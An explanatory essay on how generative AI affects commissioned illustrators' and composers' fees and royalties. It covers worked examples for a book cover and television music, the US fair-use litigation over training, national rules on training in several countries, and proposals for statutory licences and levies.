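# Copyright and royalties when generative AI replaces commissioned creative work

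## What a commission pays for and what changes when the work is generated

Copyright law lets the maker of a picture, a text, a photograph or a piece of music decide who may copy it and charge for permission. Much paid creative work relies on copyright through commissions, agreements in which a buyer pays a creator to make a particular work. For example, a publisher orders a book cover, or a television producer orders a score. Since about 2022, buyers have also been able to use generative AI models, which are programs trained by their developers on very large collections of existing works to produce images, text or music in response to a user's prompts. When a buyer uses a generated work instead of commissioning one, no illustrator or composer receives a fee. The payments that the commission would have set up for later years are also lost, and these are easier to overlook because they never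 appeared on the original invoice.

### What copyright covers

In most countries, copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new works derived from it. According to the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations*, a short guide to UK practice, protection begins as soon as the artist produces the work and lasts until 70 years after the artist's death. Copyright is separate from ownership of the physical object, so someone who buys a painting has no right to reproduce it unless the copyright came with it.

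Copyright protects expression, meaning the actual lines, words or notes, but anyone may use a work's ideas, facts and style. An illustrator who draws a fox in a raincoat waiting for a train can stop a rival from copying a substantial part of her drawing, but not from drawing another such fox, even in the same scratchy ink. Whether a part is substantial depends on its importance as well as its size, so copying one key element may be enough. US courts similarly ask whether the new work is "substantially similar" to protected parts of the old one.

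The freedom to borrow a style matters more now that a model can imitate one in seconds. The economists Liang and Lu describe the dispute in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026). Critics say that clients often pay mainly for style, so by leaving it unprotected, the law allows close substitutes that take work from the creators they imitate. Defenders of the current law reply that a right in style would give individual creators control over broad areas of creative work, and that courts would struggle to define or enforce it.

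Liang and Lu propose a different test, which no court applies. An output infringes on a work if a model could produce it from a collection containing that work, but not from the same collection without it. The test is whether the output depends on the work, regardless of how similar they look. They prove that, as the collection grows, the share of outputs that depend on no single work tends to one, provided that very unusual works are exponentially rare. If highly original works keep appearing more often than that, some outputs may continue to depend on one creator indefinitely. So even this more generous test would mainly help creators whose work is highly unusual. It would do little for a competent illustrator whose work resembles that of a hundred others in the training data, and a good deal of commissioned work is of that kind.

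### How a commission divides rights and money

Illustrators generally keep the copyright in their work and grant a licence, which is permission to use it in stated ways. The licence sets the use, period and territory, such as a book cover for two years in the UK. Any use outside those limits needs new permission and normally a further payment, called a reuse fee. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide for US designers, states that price depends on use and exclusivity, contrary to the common belief that it depends on whether the art is original or stock.

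Some buyers instead want an assignment, which transfers the copyright itself. The Australian Society of Authors' *Book Illustrations* recommends a 20% higher fee in that case, to compensate the illustrator for giving up renegotiations and royalties, which are payments that depend on later use or sales. "Buyout" is a looser term that usually means one fee in place of all later payments, whether through an assignment or a very broad licence. The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance's *Audiovisual Composers' Contracts* defines a full buyout as one that leaves the composer with no royalties, however successful the work becomes.

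Under US law, the employer or commissioning party counts as the author of a "work made for hire" from the start. A freelance commission qualifies only if it falls into a listed category, such as contributions to audiovisual works, and both sides have signed an agreement that it is a work made for hire. In the UK, a freelance composer is the first owner of the copyright, and the commissioner owns it only if the composer signs it over.

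Barr, Hesmondhalgh and colleagues (2021), in *Music Creators' Earnings Buyout Contracts in the UK Audio-visual Commissioning Sector*, examined 69 composers' contracts from the archive of the Musicians' Union. Sixty-one took rights for the whole life of copyright, but only 18 were full buyouts. Many composers who sign over their rights therefore continue to earn from the music, mainly through the "writer's share", which is at least half of the royalty due when a broadcaster or anyone else performs it in public. No commissioner can require a member of PRS for Music to sign that share over. PRS, the UK's collecting society for composers, songwriters and music publishers, licenses their works together and divides the income among them. Both advertising contracts were full buyouts, as were seven of the 15 for film and three of the 18 for television. The sample is small, and the researchers do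 not present it as representative.

The protection is weaker in the United States. Barr and colleagues recount that in 2019 the cable operator Discovery Networks was accused of telling composers to give up their performance royalties or have their music removed from its programmes, including existing ones.

A commission can also bring credit. Moral rights, which stay with creators even after they assign the copyright, include the right to be credited and the right to object to damaging alterations. A UK illustrator has to assert the right to credit in writing, and can agree to waive it. US law grants moral rights only for a narrow class of visual art, so credit there depends mostly on the contract. Credit has some commercial value because a name on a book jacket is one way art directors find illustrators.

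### How a model turns existing works into new ones

To build a model, a developer first gathers works, often by downloading millions of them from the web, and stores copies. Training runs those copies through a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers. With text, the network predicts the next word of a passage; with pictures, it typically reconstructs an image to which the developer has added random noise. An algorithm compares each attempt with the original and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the numbers capture regularities across the collection, such as how watercolour bleeds at an edge, and the developer no longer needs the copies. A user's prompt then guides the network in generating a new work. Most outputs reproduce no single source, though large models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them almost exactly.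 Copyright law is therefore relevant both to the copying during training and to any close resemblance between an output and an existing work.

In the United States, a developer who trained a model on copyrighted work without permission will usually plead fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original; the nature of the copied work; how much the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the original. Liang and Lu note that courts have accepted copying on a huge scale for search and indexing, where the public saw little of the copied material. A book-cover generator is a harder case because its output can compete for the same jobs as the pictures it was trained on.

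European Union law relies on fixed exceptions. Its 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works in bulk. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Anyone else with lawful access, including companies, may mine them unless the rightsholder has opted out. The UK's exception, in force since 2014, covers only non-commercial research.

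### A book cover

For example, a London publisher might sell a novel in the UK and the Commonwealth. A US publisher later buys the American rights and wants the same cover, and the London publisher then shows the cover picture in a television advertisement.

The London Freelance Branch's *Illustrations and cartoons* lists undated minimum rates suggested by the branch's parent union, the National Union of Journalists. The minimum for a book jacket is £650 for the UK and Commonwealth excluding Canada, and £690 for a territory such as the United States. The Brighton Illustrators Group's *Derek Brazell’s Advice on Fees*, notes from a talk on behalf of the Association of Illustrators, lists £800 to £1,000 for an adult fiction cover in the UK and Commonwealth for the full period of copyright. The example below uses the lower union rates and assumes an advertising fee and a price for a month's subscription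 to an image generator.

| Event | Commissioned cover | Generated cover |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | London publisher pays illustrator £650 | London publisher pays model company £20 (assumed) |
| Reuse on US edition | US publisher pays illustrator £690 | Illustrator receives nothing |
| Broadcast in a TV advertisement | London publisher pays illustrator £400 (assumed) | Illustrator receives nothing |
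| Each copy sold | Nothing more, as the fee is flat | Nothing |
| Credit | Illustrator's name on the jacket | No illustrator to name |
| Illustrator's total | £1,740 | £0 |

Even without the assumed advertising fee, the second licence is worth slightly more than the original job. This book is a fortunate case, because many covers are never used again. For those, the loss is the £650 and the credit.

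The illustrator's income depends as much on the contract as on the sales. If the London publisher had bought world rights in all languages from the start, the union's minimum would have been £920, against £1,340 for the two separate licences. If it had taken an assignment of copyright at the Australian society's 20% premium, the illustrator would have received £780. That extra £130 makes up for losing a possible £690 only if the chance of an American edition with the same cover is below about one in five. An illustrator who routinely assigns copyright has therefore already sold the later income cheaply, and has less of it to lose when the publisher starts generating covers.

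### Ten minutes of television music

The second example is a BBC1 documentary with ten minutes of background music. Barr and colleagues reproduce the Musicians' Union's guideline fees, which for television documentaries ranged from £34 to £400 a minute and averaged £117. At the average rate, the production company pays the composer £1,170. That fee often has to cover the recording as well as the composition, as it did in 51 of the 69 contracts in Barr and colleagues' sample.

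For broadcasts, the BBC pays PRS for Music an annual licence fee, which PRS divides using records of what each channel played. According to PRS for Music's *TV royalties*, each minute of music is weighted by one, two or three depending on the time of day, with the top weight for 6pm to 11pm. PRS divides the channel's revenue by the total of weighted minutes to get a basic rate, then multiplies that rate by each minute's weight. *Learn to earn broadcast royalties* (Awbi, 2012) put a minute on BBC1 in the evening at £69.21. As a rough guide, ten minutes at that old rate would earn £692, and a repeat on a weekday morning would earn a third of that, £231, under the current weights.

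| Event | Commissioned music | Generated music |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Production company pays composer £1,170 | Production company pays model company £20 (assumed) |
| First broadcast, evening | BBC pays PRS its annual fee; PRS pays £692 for this music | BBC pays the same annual fee; no composer to receive a share |
| Reuse as a morning repeat | PRS pays £231 from the same source | No composer to receive a share |
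| Reuse on a streaming service | Service pays PRS; amount varies with streams and revenue | No composer to receive a share |
| Credit | Composer's name in the titles | No composer to name |
| Total before streaming | £2,093 | £0 to any composer |

Royalties make up 44% of the commissioned total after two broadcasts. If the production company also acts as music publisher and takes half of the royalty, the composer's £923 falls to about £461. PRS also keeps an administration charge, which PRS for Music's *Administration rates* lists as 13% for BBC television.

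Streaming income is much harder to predict, and PRS declines to publish guide rates for it. In 2017 The Composer Works' *How do artists earn royalties for their music on Netflix?* described a system in which one minute of music, streamed once, earned one point. Each point was worth the service's total payment divided by the total number of points. A music publisher told Barr and colleagues about two internationally successful dramas, each in its third series. The composer for a UK commercial broadcaster's drama received roughly £125,000 in royalties, and the composer for a US streaming service's drama received £30,000. Only the broadcaster's deal included a share of mechanical rights, which cover copying the music into a programme or recording. These figures exclude upfront fees, so they don't show which composer earned more overall.

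In the right-hand column of the table, the production company chooses the music, but the broadcaster pays the royalty as an annual lump sum. Generating the music therefore saves nobody the £692, at least at first. If PRS leaves generated minutes out of its count, the money goes to the composers whose music is still broadcast. In an invented example, a channel pays £1 million for 20,000 weighted minutes, or £50 each. If producers generate a tenth of that music, the remaining 18,000 minutes earn about £55.56 each. This arrangement seems unlikely to survive the next negotiation, when the broadcaster can point out that it is using less of the music PRS licenses.

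American television works in much the same way, despite the work-made-for-hire rule. BMI, one of the main US collecting societies, pays royalties out of broadcasters' licence fees. Its payment rules, *U.S. Television Royalties*, base royalties on the length and type of use and on audience size. Production companies report the music on cue sheets. Background music written for a programme and library music both qualify.

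### What the buyer gains and gives up

Both tables show a clear saving on the commission fee, but producers already had a cheap alternative in library music, which composers write in advance for use off the shelf. Under PRS for Music's *Independent Production Companies (IPC) licence*, library music costs £70 a track in 2026 for worldwide use in all media, or £250 an episode for a series of four or more. PRS for Music's *Independent Production Company (IPC)* (2025) lists a single track at £221, so the price has fallen by about two thirds in a year if the categories match. PRS gives no reason, and competition from generated music is only one possible explanation. At £250 an episode, a producer who switches from the library to a generator saves little, but the library composer still loses the broadcast royalty.

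Speed is probably the larger attraction for a buyer with a deadline. A generator returns a picture or a track within minutes, while a commission commonly takes days or weeks. An illustrator's contract typically covers a rough sketch and a limited number of changes, whereas a model's user can request fifty versions at almost no cost. Someone still has to choose among those versions, and the buyer no longer has an artist who might point out that the brief is wrong.

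Buyers can also mix the two, generating a rough and then hiring an illustrator to finish it. The illustrator then earns a smaller fee, a loss that a comparison of commissioned and generated work misses. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, an invitation to UK illustrators to take part in a survey, mentions AI images appearing in the commissioning process, along with altered briefs, lower fees and shorter deadlines. It reports no results, so it is evidence of what the trade body is hearing, but not of how common these changes are.

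A commissioned picture is easier to keep exclusive than a generated one. An illustrator can promise a publisher that no other book will carry the picture, and can use copyright to enforce the promise. With a generated image, another user may get a similar result from a similar prompt. The buyer may also have no copyright to enforce, because the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as an author.

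The buyer also gets a warranty, the creator's contractual promise that the work is original and infringes nobody's rights. If the promise proves false, the buyer has a claim against the creator. A freelancer with modest savings cannot cover a large lawsuit, so the warranty is useful partly because it comes from someone who knows where the picture came from. The user of a model does not know this. Some model companies offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of infringement claims, but usually with conditions.

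Music buyers care a lot about clean rights, and until recently this helped composers. Broadcasters told Barr and colleagues that licensing commercial recordings had become so troublesome that they preferred to commission music. One public broadcaster reported that its use of commercial music fell by 30% to 50% between 2016 and 2020. Generated tracks also offer clean rights, with no composer to negotiate with and no performers to pay, so the same preference may now reduce commissions.

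In both examples, a creator's only possible connection to the generated work is the copying done in training, and most reform proposals start there. Under one proposal, developers would need permission, usually a paid training licence, before they copy a work. Under the opposite proposal, they could train without permission or payment, and copyright would apply only to outputs that copy protected expression. A compromise would let developers train without permission but make them pay creators, for instance through a statutory licence, a legal rule that allows a use in return for a set payment. The fourth proposal would protect the commission itself, through contracts and collective agreements that limit when a buyer may use generated work instead.

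## For and against requiring permission to train

Creators' groups, record labels and music publishers want developers to get permission before copying a work for training. AI developers want to train without asking, and some copyright scholars, libraries and authors agree with them. Both sides have argued this in American courts, often in amicus briefs, which people outside a lawsuit file to advise the judges.

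One case drew 22 such briefs. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, used material derived from those headnotes to train a rival search engine. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed a year later, citing the cost of the litigation. When Ross appealed against a ruling that its copying was not fair use, ten briefs supported it and twelve supported Thomson Reuters, according to LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025). Technology trade groups and several library and digital-rights organisations backed Ross. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) backed Thomson Reuters because they saw Ross as a smaller version of the companies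 that now generate songs. Ross lost the appeal in September 2026.

### The case for permission

Training starts with a complete copy of each work, and copyright controls copying. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) quotes a joint brief in which the RIAA and NMPA accuse AI companies of duplicating "virtually all copyrighted music on the internet". The associations cite Suno, a music generator that Universal and Sony are suing. Suno told the court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. In a separate brief, fifteen law professors added that an owner controls copying even when the copier never shows the copies to anyone. They wrote that the exception "would swallow copyright law whole" if developers could excuse themselves by saying they only wanted the facts inside a work.

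Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit with more than 3,000 members who want their work widely read, replied in its brief for Ross that courts have long excused "intermediate copying", meaning private copies made in the course of producing something else. A scholarly society copied a whole unpublished manuscript in order to study it, a plagiarism detector turned students' essays into digital fingerprints, and Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable. In each case the public received something other than a substitute for the original. These precedents support copying as such, but they are less helpful to a company whose product generates the same kind of work it copied, which the plagiarism detector did not do.

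The labels and music publishers put most weight on that difference. In their view, a developer that copies songs to supply songs has the same purpose as the songwriter. They rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed a Warhol portrait to a magazine in competition with the photographer whose picture he had used. MLex's *Music associations back Thomson Reuters' win in US copyright case* (2025) summarises their position as a flat rule that training a model on works to compete with and substitute for them can never be fair use. They also point to the volume of generated music. The streaming service Deezer was receiving over 50,000 fully generated tracks a day in November 2025, about a third of its deliveries, and nearly 90,000 a day by July 2026. Those figures count uploads, so they measure how much new music competes for listeners, not how much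 income musicians have lost. The Center for Art Law told the same court that mass copying disrupts visual artists' income from commissions, according to Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case*.

Authors Alliance answered that the trial judge had confused competing users with competing uses. Lawyers read Westlaw's headnotes, while Ross's algorithm extracted statistical relationships from them. Authors Alliance argued that the judge's approach would make even a parody of a song suspect, because the parodist and the original artist both work in music. But it came close to a concession when it argued that Ross had done no harm because it returned only public-domain judgments, unlike an AI output that "might directly replace a copyrighted work and displace sales". Picture and song generators are much closer to that second case, so the competitor argument is stronger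 against them than it was against Ross.

Rightsholders also say that free training would cost them licence sales they are already making. In March 2026 the RIAA and seven other music groups backed publishers who are suing the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026) cites training licences or partnerships between the major labels and the music generators Udio, Klay and Stability AI. The Association of American Publishers listed over 40 deals in its brief in the Ross case, and valued the training-data market at $6 billion, with a projected rise to $52.4 billion by 2035. The projection comes from a group that has an interest in a high figure, but the deals are public.

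The usual objection is that this reasoning is circular. An owner could in theory charge for any use, so if a lost licence fee counted as harm, the owner would win every fair use case. Authors Alliance cites an earlier dispute over concert posters, in which an appeals court held that an owner's willingness to license images did not by itself establish a market. The RIAA responds that signed deals remove the circularity because the market is no longer hypothetical. They probably do remove some of it, but a developer facing a lawsuit has a reason to buy a licence that it would not have if training were clearly legal without one. Part of the price in today's deals therefore reflects legal uncertainty, and a firm ruling for developers would shrink the market that the deals are supposed to prove.

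Requiring permission also gives owners bargaining power. An owner who cannot refuse cannot hold out for a better price, or keep drawings out of a generator whatever the offer. News/Media Alliance (2026), the trade body for American news and magazine publishers, made this point with other signatories in a letter to Australia's prime minister. They wrote that letting developers take works by default would devalue any payment owners could negotiate. Owners fear a repeat of the Ross case, in which Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and Ross went ahead with material derived from the headnotes.

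Authors Alliance argues that a use can still be fair after the user has asked for permission and been refused. Copyright has never given owners a veto over every use. The group's brief cites one court that found fair use when a biographer used quotations against the copyright holder's wishes, and another that found it when a blogger used an unflattering photograph for critical commentary.

A veto also helps some creators much more than others. It belongs to whoever owns the copyright, and most of the UK composers' contracts described earlier took the music rights for the whole life of copyright, so the commissioner or a publisher could decide whether to license the music for training. An illustrator who has kept her copyright can refuse, but if a hundred others draw much as she does, the developer can train on their work instead and lose very little. Owners of large catalogues, creators whose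 work is unusual and groups who refuse together have much more bargaining power.

### The case for free training

People have always been free to learn style and technique from other people's work. Authors Alliance gives the examples of artists sketching famous paintings and students translating passages for practice. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Edward Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, made the related argument that large-scale training began with university researchers, who found that bigger and more varied collections made models work. Their purpose was to build a new technology, not to republish the books. Lee would still hold developers responsible for what their models produce. If a picture "in the style of" an illustrator copies protected elements of her drawings, she can sue over that picture.

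The music industry has relied on this freedom too. After the "Blurred Lines" decision made songwriters nervous about sounding like anyone else, the RIAA urged a court to protect new songs influenced by "unprotected, pre-existing thematic ideas", as Techdirt's *RIAA Of Six Years Ago Debunks RIAA Of Today’s AI Lawsuit Claims* (2024) recalls. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly convincing, because the RIAA was defending songwriters who had heard older records, whereas an AI developer stores copies of them.

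Rightsholders deny that a model learns as a student does. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, argued in a brief in the Ross case that turning text into numbers is only re-encoding, and that if re-encoding were enough, any mass digital processing of text would qualify. The comparison with a student is awkward for both sides. Lee quotes Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in a 2025 case brought by authors and found its purpose transformative partly because a model takes in a book differently from a person. The legal defence that has worked therefore contradicts the popular defence of training, which likens the model to a human reader.

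A second argument for allowing training without permission is that copyright does not protect creators from competition by new works. Copyright exists to encourage new works, and new works compete with old ones. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), the copyright scholar Matthew Sag argued that if an AI system helps somebody write a different novel, competing for readers does not make that novel an infringing copy. He therefore rejects market dilution, the theory that a large volume of generated works harms the market for the works a model was trained on even when no output copies any of them. An illustrator has no claim against a newcomer who draws in a similar manner and charges half as much, so on this view she should have none against a generator that does the same.

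The labels and publishers reply that the newcomer did not copy her entire portfolio to get started. They accept competition, including from machines, but want the competitor to pay for its materials. The Association of American Publishers also answers the argument about new works, saying that if developers can copy freely, authors will write less and publishers will invest less. Which side is right depends on whether generated works count as part of the supply that copyright is meant to encourage. That supply will increase enormously if they count, but may decline if only human work does. Neither group of briefs offers much evidence on the size of any decline.

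Developers' most practical argument is that they could not get permission if they tried. Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does through the American collecting society ASCAP, but says it cannot work for billions. He says the deals in the headlines cover a tiny fraction of what the largest models need, and that the owners who can sell access are those with concentrated, valuable collections, such as the discussion site Reddit. If tracing and signing the owner of each work cost $5, a developer would spend $5 billion on a billion works before paying any creator, which only the richest companies could afford. It would still miss the works whose owners nobody can find.

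In reply, the RIAA notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, and argues that a duty to license would not stop AI development. The Center for Art Law points to Adobe's Firefly image generator and to the picture libraries Shutterstock and Getty as evidence that licensed models are possible. But even a well-funded company can't get permission from an owner it can't find, and the difficulty of getting permission varies a great deal by medium. A few companies control most commercially successful recordings, and picture libraries already have contracts with their photographers. Text on the open web has countless owners, most of whom have never licensed anything. The argument that permission is impractical is therefore weakest for music generators and strongest for general-purpose text models.

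Free training also benefits people who would never have commissioned anyone. Ross told the appeals court that its tool increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025), and Authors Alliance expected cheaper research to help individuals and nonprofits. The same reasoning applies to pictures and music. A self-published novelist with £100 to spend would not have paid the union minimum of £650 for a cover, so if she generates one, she gets a better cover and no illustrator loses a fee.

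That is true of her, but the publisher who would have paid £650 can use the same generator, and no rule about training can apply to one of them and not the other. She would also still have licensed generators under a permission rule. If a developer gave a quarter of its revenue to rightsholders and raised its price to keep its own income unchanged, the £20 subscription assumed earlier would become about £27, still far below the cost of a commission. The novelist would lose much more if permission proved so hard to get that nobody could build a good generator, or if the rule ended the free ones. Her interest in free training therefore depends largely on whether Sag is right about the billions of owners.

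### How the rules work in practice

Local law determines whether developers may train on a work if its owner does nothing. An opt-in rule requires the owner's permission, while an opt-out rule allows training unless the owner objects. Some countries allow training even if the owner objects. The table shows the position for commercial training in December 2026.

| Place | May a company train without permission? | What can an owner who objects do? |
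|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Sue, if the copying took place in the UK |
| Australia | No, but ministers are considering changes | Sue, if the copying took place in Australia |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | Publish a machine-readable objection |
| United States | Sometimes, under fair use | Sue, and let a court weigh the four factors |
| Japan | Yes, for analysis | Show that the training unreasonably harms the owner's interests |
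| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | Restrict access, for example with a paywall |

A serious weakness of opt-in is that national copyright law covers only acts within the country, so a developer can train in the United States and sell the finished model in London or Sydney. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. Australians can use its models in the meantime. The permission rule has kept some training, and the data centre investment that comes with it, out of Australia, but Australian illustrators' clients can still get generated work.

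Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, an owner who wants to keep online works out of commercial training must opt out by reserving the rights in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means". The common tool is robots.txt, a small file on a website that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. News/Media Alliance and its fellow signatories call the opt-out unworkable and say that European experience shows opt-outs failing. They are campaigning against one, but the limits of robots.txt support their complaint. The file covers only the website it is on, so an illustrator can block crawlers from her own portfolio but not from the publisher's catalogue, an online bookshop or a reader's blog, all of which may show the same picture. Opting out also comes too late for models that have already trained on it. A block that is too broad may hide her portfolio from the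 search engines that art directors use to find her.

An illustrator who opts out also has no good way to check whether developers comply. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Dmitry Kochetkov, a researcher at Leiden University, explained in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) that this summary is copyright owners' only routine source of information, since they cannot inspect the training collection. The European Commission's template for the summaries asks for the names of large datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of web domains by volume. A newspaper might learn from this whether a developer used its site, but an illustrator will not learn whether a particular picture of hers was in the collection.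 Kochetkov coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents on AI training, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found none that gives authors a general right to acknowledgement when a developer trains on their work.

Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, states that a developer selling a model in the EU should respect EU opt-outs wherever it trained the model. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, describes the recital as an attempt to stop developers from relying on looser American rules. A recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties by itself, so it is unclear how far a copyright owner could rely on it.

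Japan and Singapore come closest to the free-training position. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use works for data analysis if the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments they express. The theory is that a machine only measures a picture and does not enjoy it as a viewer would. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. In 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance that excludes some training, notably training on one creator's works so that the model will reproduce that creator's expression, although imitating only the style remains free.

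Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", by companies as well as researchers. The developer must have lawful access to the work, but the owner cannot remove the permission by contract. If a picture library in Singapore sells a subscription that forbids training on its pictures, that term has no effect. The owner can still charge for access.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

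The UK government had favoured an EU-style opt-out, but on 18 March 2026 the Secretary of State announced that it was no longer the preferred option, and the government has not chosen another. In July, after Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US case, publishers urged ministers to make AI companies buy licences (Koopman, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*, 2026). Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training and gathered over 10,000 signatures. The government answered in August that it would look at "best practice" on transparency as part of a wider review.

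By October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary committee on culture, was asking which minister was in charge. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their works online and what it was doing to support collective licensing. Until ministers decide, commercial developers still need permission to train in the UK, so creators have kept the rule they wanted but have no new way to find out who has broken it.

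In the United States, Congress has left the matter to the courts, as Lee advised, but the executive branch has now taken a side. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document giving the government's view in a case between other parties, in the New York litigation against OpenAI. It urged the judge to treat training language models as fair use and to consider any infringing outputs separately, warning that a broad duty to license would threaten American innovation, competition and national security. It also called market dilution "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Sag notes that he and his co-authors had made much the same argument against dilution in their brief in the Ross appeal.

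The statement is a victory for developers, but Sag, who agrees with most of it, notes that the judge can ignore it. It also doesn't represent a settled view across the federal government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies, and the US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that training does not automatically qualify as fair use. The appeals court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed. Copyright owners are still suing, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright cases that month.

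Australia has changed direction most sharply. In October 2025, its government ruled out an exception for text and data mining. In July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no company should train on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over the price. By then, AI companies were offering to pay into a fund for creatives if the law let them train. In September, a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to allow training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

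The government had published no draft law by 2 November, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry organisations, wrote to Albanese about the options it understood were being considered. They included a statutory licence, licensing quotas, and extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society can license the works of creators who have never joined it. News/Media Alliance describes reports of a related scheme, a "safe harbor" from copyright claims for developers that pay into a pool or sign a set number of deals. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), retelling a Guardian report, adds that owners could block training through digital protections. That would make the scheme an opt-out, with the same difficulties as the European one over copies on other people's websites.

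Opposition grew through October and November. All 23 members of the UK's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter against an Australian opt-out, presumably with their own government in mind too. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a poll of 1,524 adults, released by the Australian record industry's trade body, in which 78% wanted to keep the permission rule and 9% wanted to remove it. A trade body can influence the wording of a poll it commissions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

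A former chair of Australia's competition regulator has proposed licensing negotiations or court intervention instead of the government's options. He also warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when a federal law acquires property. If a court found that a compulsory training scheme acquires property, the scheme's validity would depend on how much it paid.

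## Payment without a right to refuse

A statutory licence like the one Australian ministers are considering would entitle creators to payment but would not let them stop developers from training AI on their work. Supporters of such schemes agree with developers that nobody can negotiate with the owners of billions of works, but they also agree with creators that a company selling substitutes for human work owes something to the people whose work it used. Radio already works this way in many countries, where a singer can't stop a station from playing her released recording but the station has to pay for it.

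### What to charge for

Depending on the proposal, payment is triggered by copying works to train a model, earning money from AI, or selling a product that competes with human creators.

Under a statutory licence on training, the legislature makes the copying legal, and a public authority then sets a royalty, usually as a percentage of the developer's revenue. The developer pays it to a collecting society, which deducts its costs and divides the rest. The economist Peukert (2025) recommended this design to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in *The economics of copyright and AI*. He wants a royalty just high enough to keep new works coming, because a model loses value as its training data goes out of date, and creators who expect no return may make less new work. Compensation for past copying has little to do with his argument, since paying for existing works does not produce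 more of them.

He measures freshness by dividing the new works made in a period by the number needed to replace those that have gone stale. If the ratio is one or more, the AI keeps its full value. Below one, it loses value, and a separate parameter determines how quickly. The money available to creators is:

pool = (1 − administrative share) × royalty rate × AI revenue

A higher rate enlarges the pool at first, but it also raises prices, and some users leave. Once the pool pays for enough new work, raising the rate further mainly moves money from users to creators and adds overhead.

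Peukert ran the model with illustrative figures, which he warns are not policy advice. The statutory licence produced total benefits of $98.8 billion a year. A market in which developers need permission produced $84.6 billion, free training $79.8 billion, and free training with an opt-out $73.9 billion. But users receive $96.7 billion of the benefits under the statutory licence. Creators receive about $2.2 billion in royalties and spend almost all of it on making the extra work, which leaves them $3 million better off. They gain $32.2 billion in the permission market, so an illustrator might reasonably prefer that market even though Peukert ranks it second.

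In this run, the best royalty, which Peukert calls "modest", is about half of the AI companies' sales. The share is this high because sales in the model are under $5 billion a year. With sales of $20 billion, a rate of about 12% would raise the same sum.

Under a levy on AI revenue, companies pay a percentage of turnover whether or not anyone can show which works they copied. The levy is simple to collect as a result, but it also covers revenue unrelated to pictures or songs, such as sales of a programming assistant.

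*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a tax that would leave companies free to use data but encourage them to change how they obtain it. A government could lower the tax for companies that pay creators directly or disclose their training sources. It would also have to decide whom to tax. A tax on firms that assemble training datasets may miss the companies that profit most from them, while a tax on companies that offer the finished tools penalises scraping only indirectly.

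A charge on outputs would leave training free. In *Win-Win*, the legal scholar Senftleben (2025) proposes that the provider of a generative AI system should pay if the system's output could substitute for human work. The test would be whether the system can generate content that copyright would protect if a person had made it, so nobody would examine individual pictures. A provider whose system meets this test would pay a share of its revenue to collecting societies, which would use the money to support human authors. Senftleben adapts the wording from an EU rule that makes broadcasters pay performers and record producers.

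Most outputs contain none of a particular creator's protected expression, so he needs a different legal basis for the charge. He takes one from Adolf Dietz, a copyright scholar who argued in 1990 that living authors, as a group, should share in the income from works whose copyright has expired. The German government had included a similar right in its proposals for the 1965 copyright act, but the legislature left it out.

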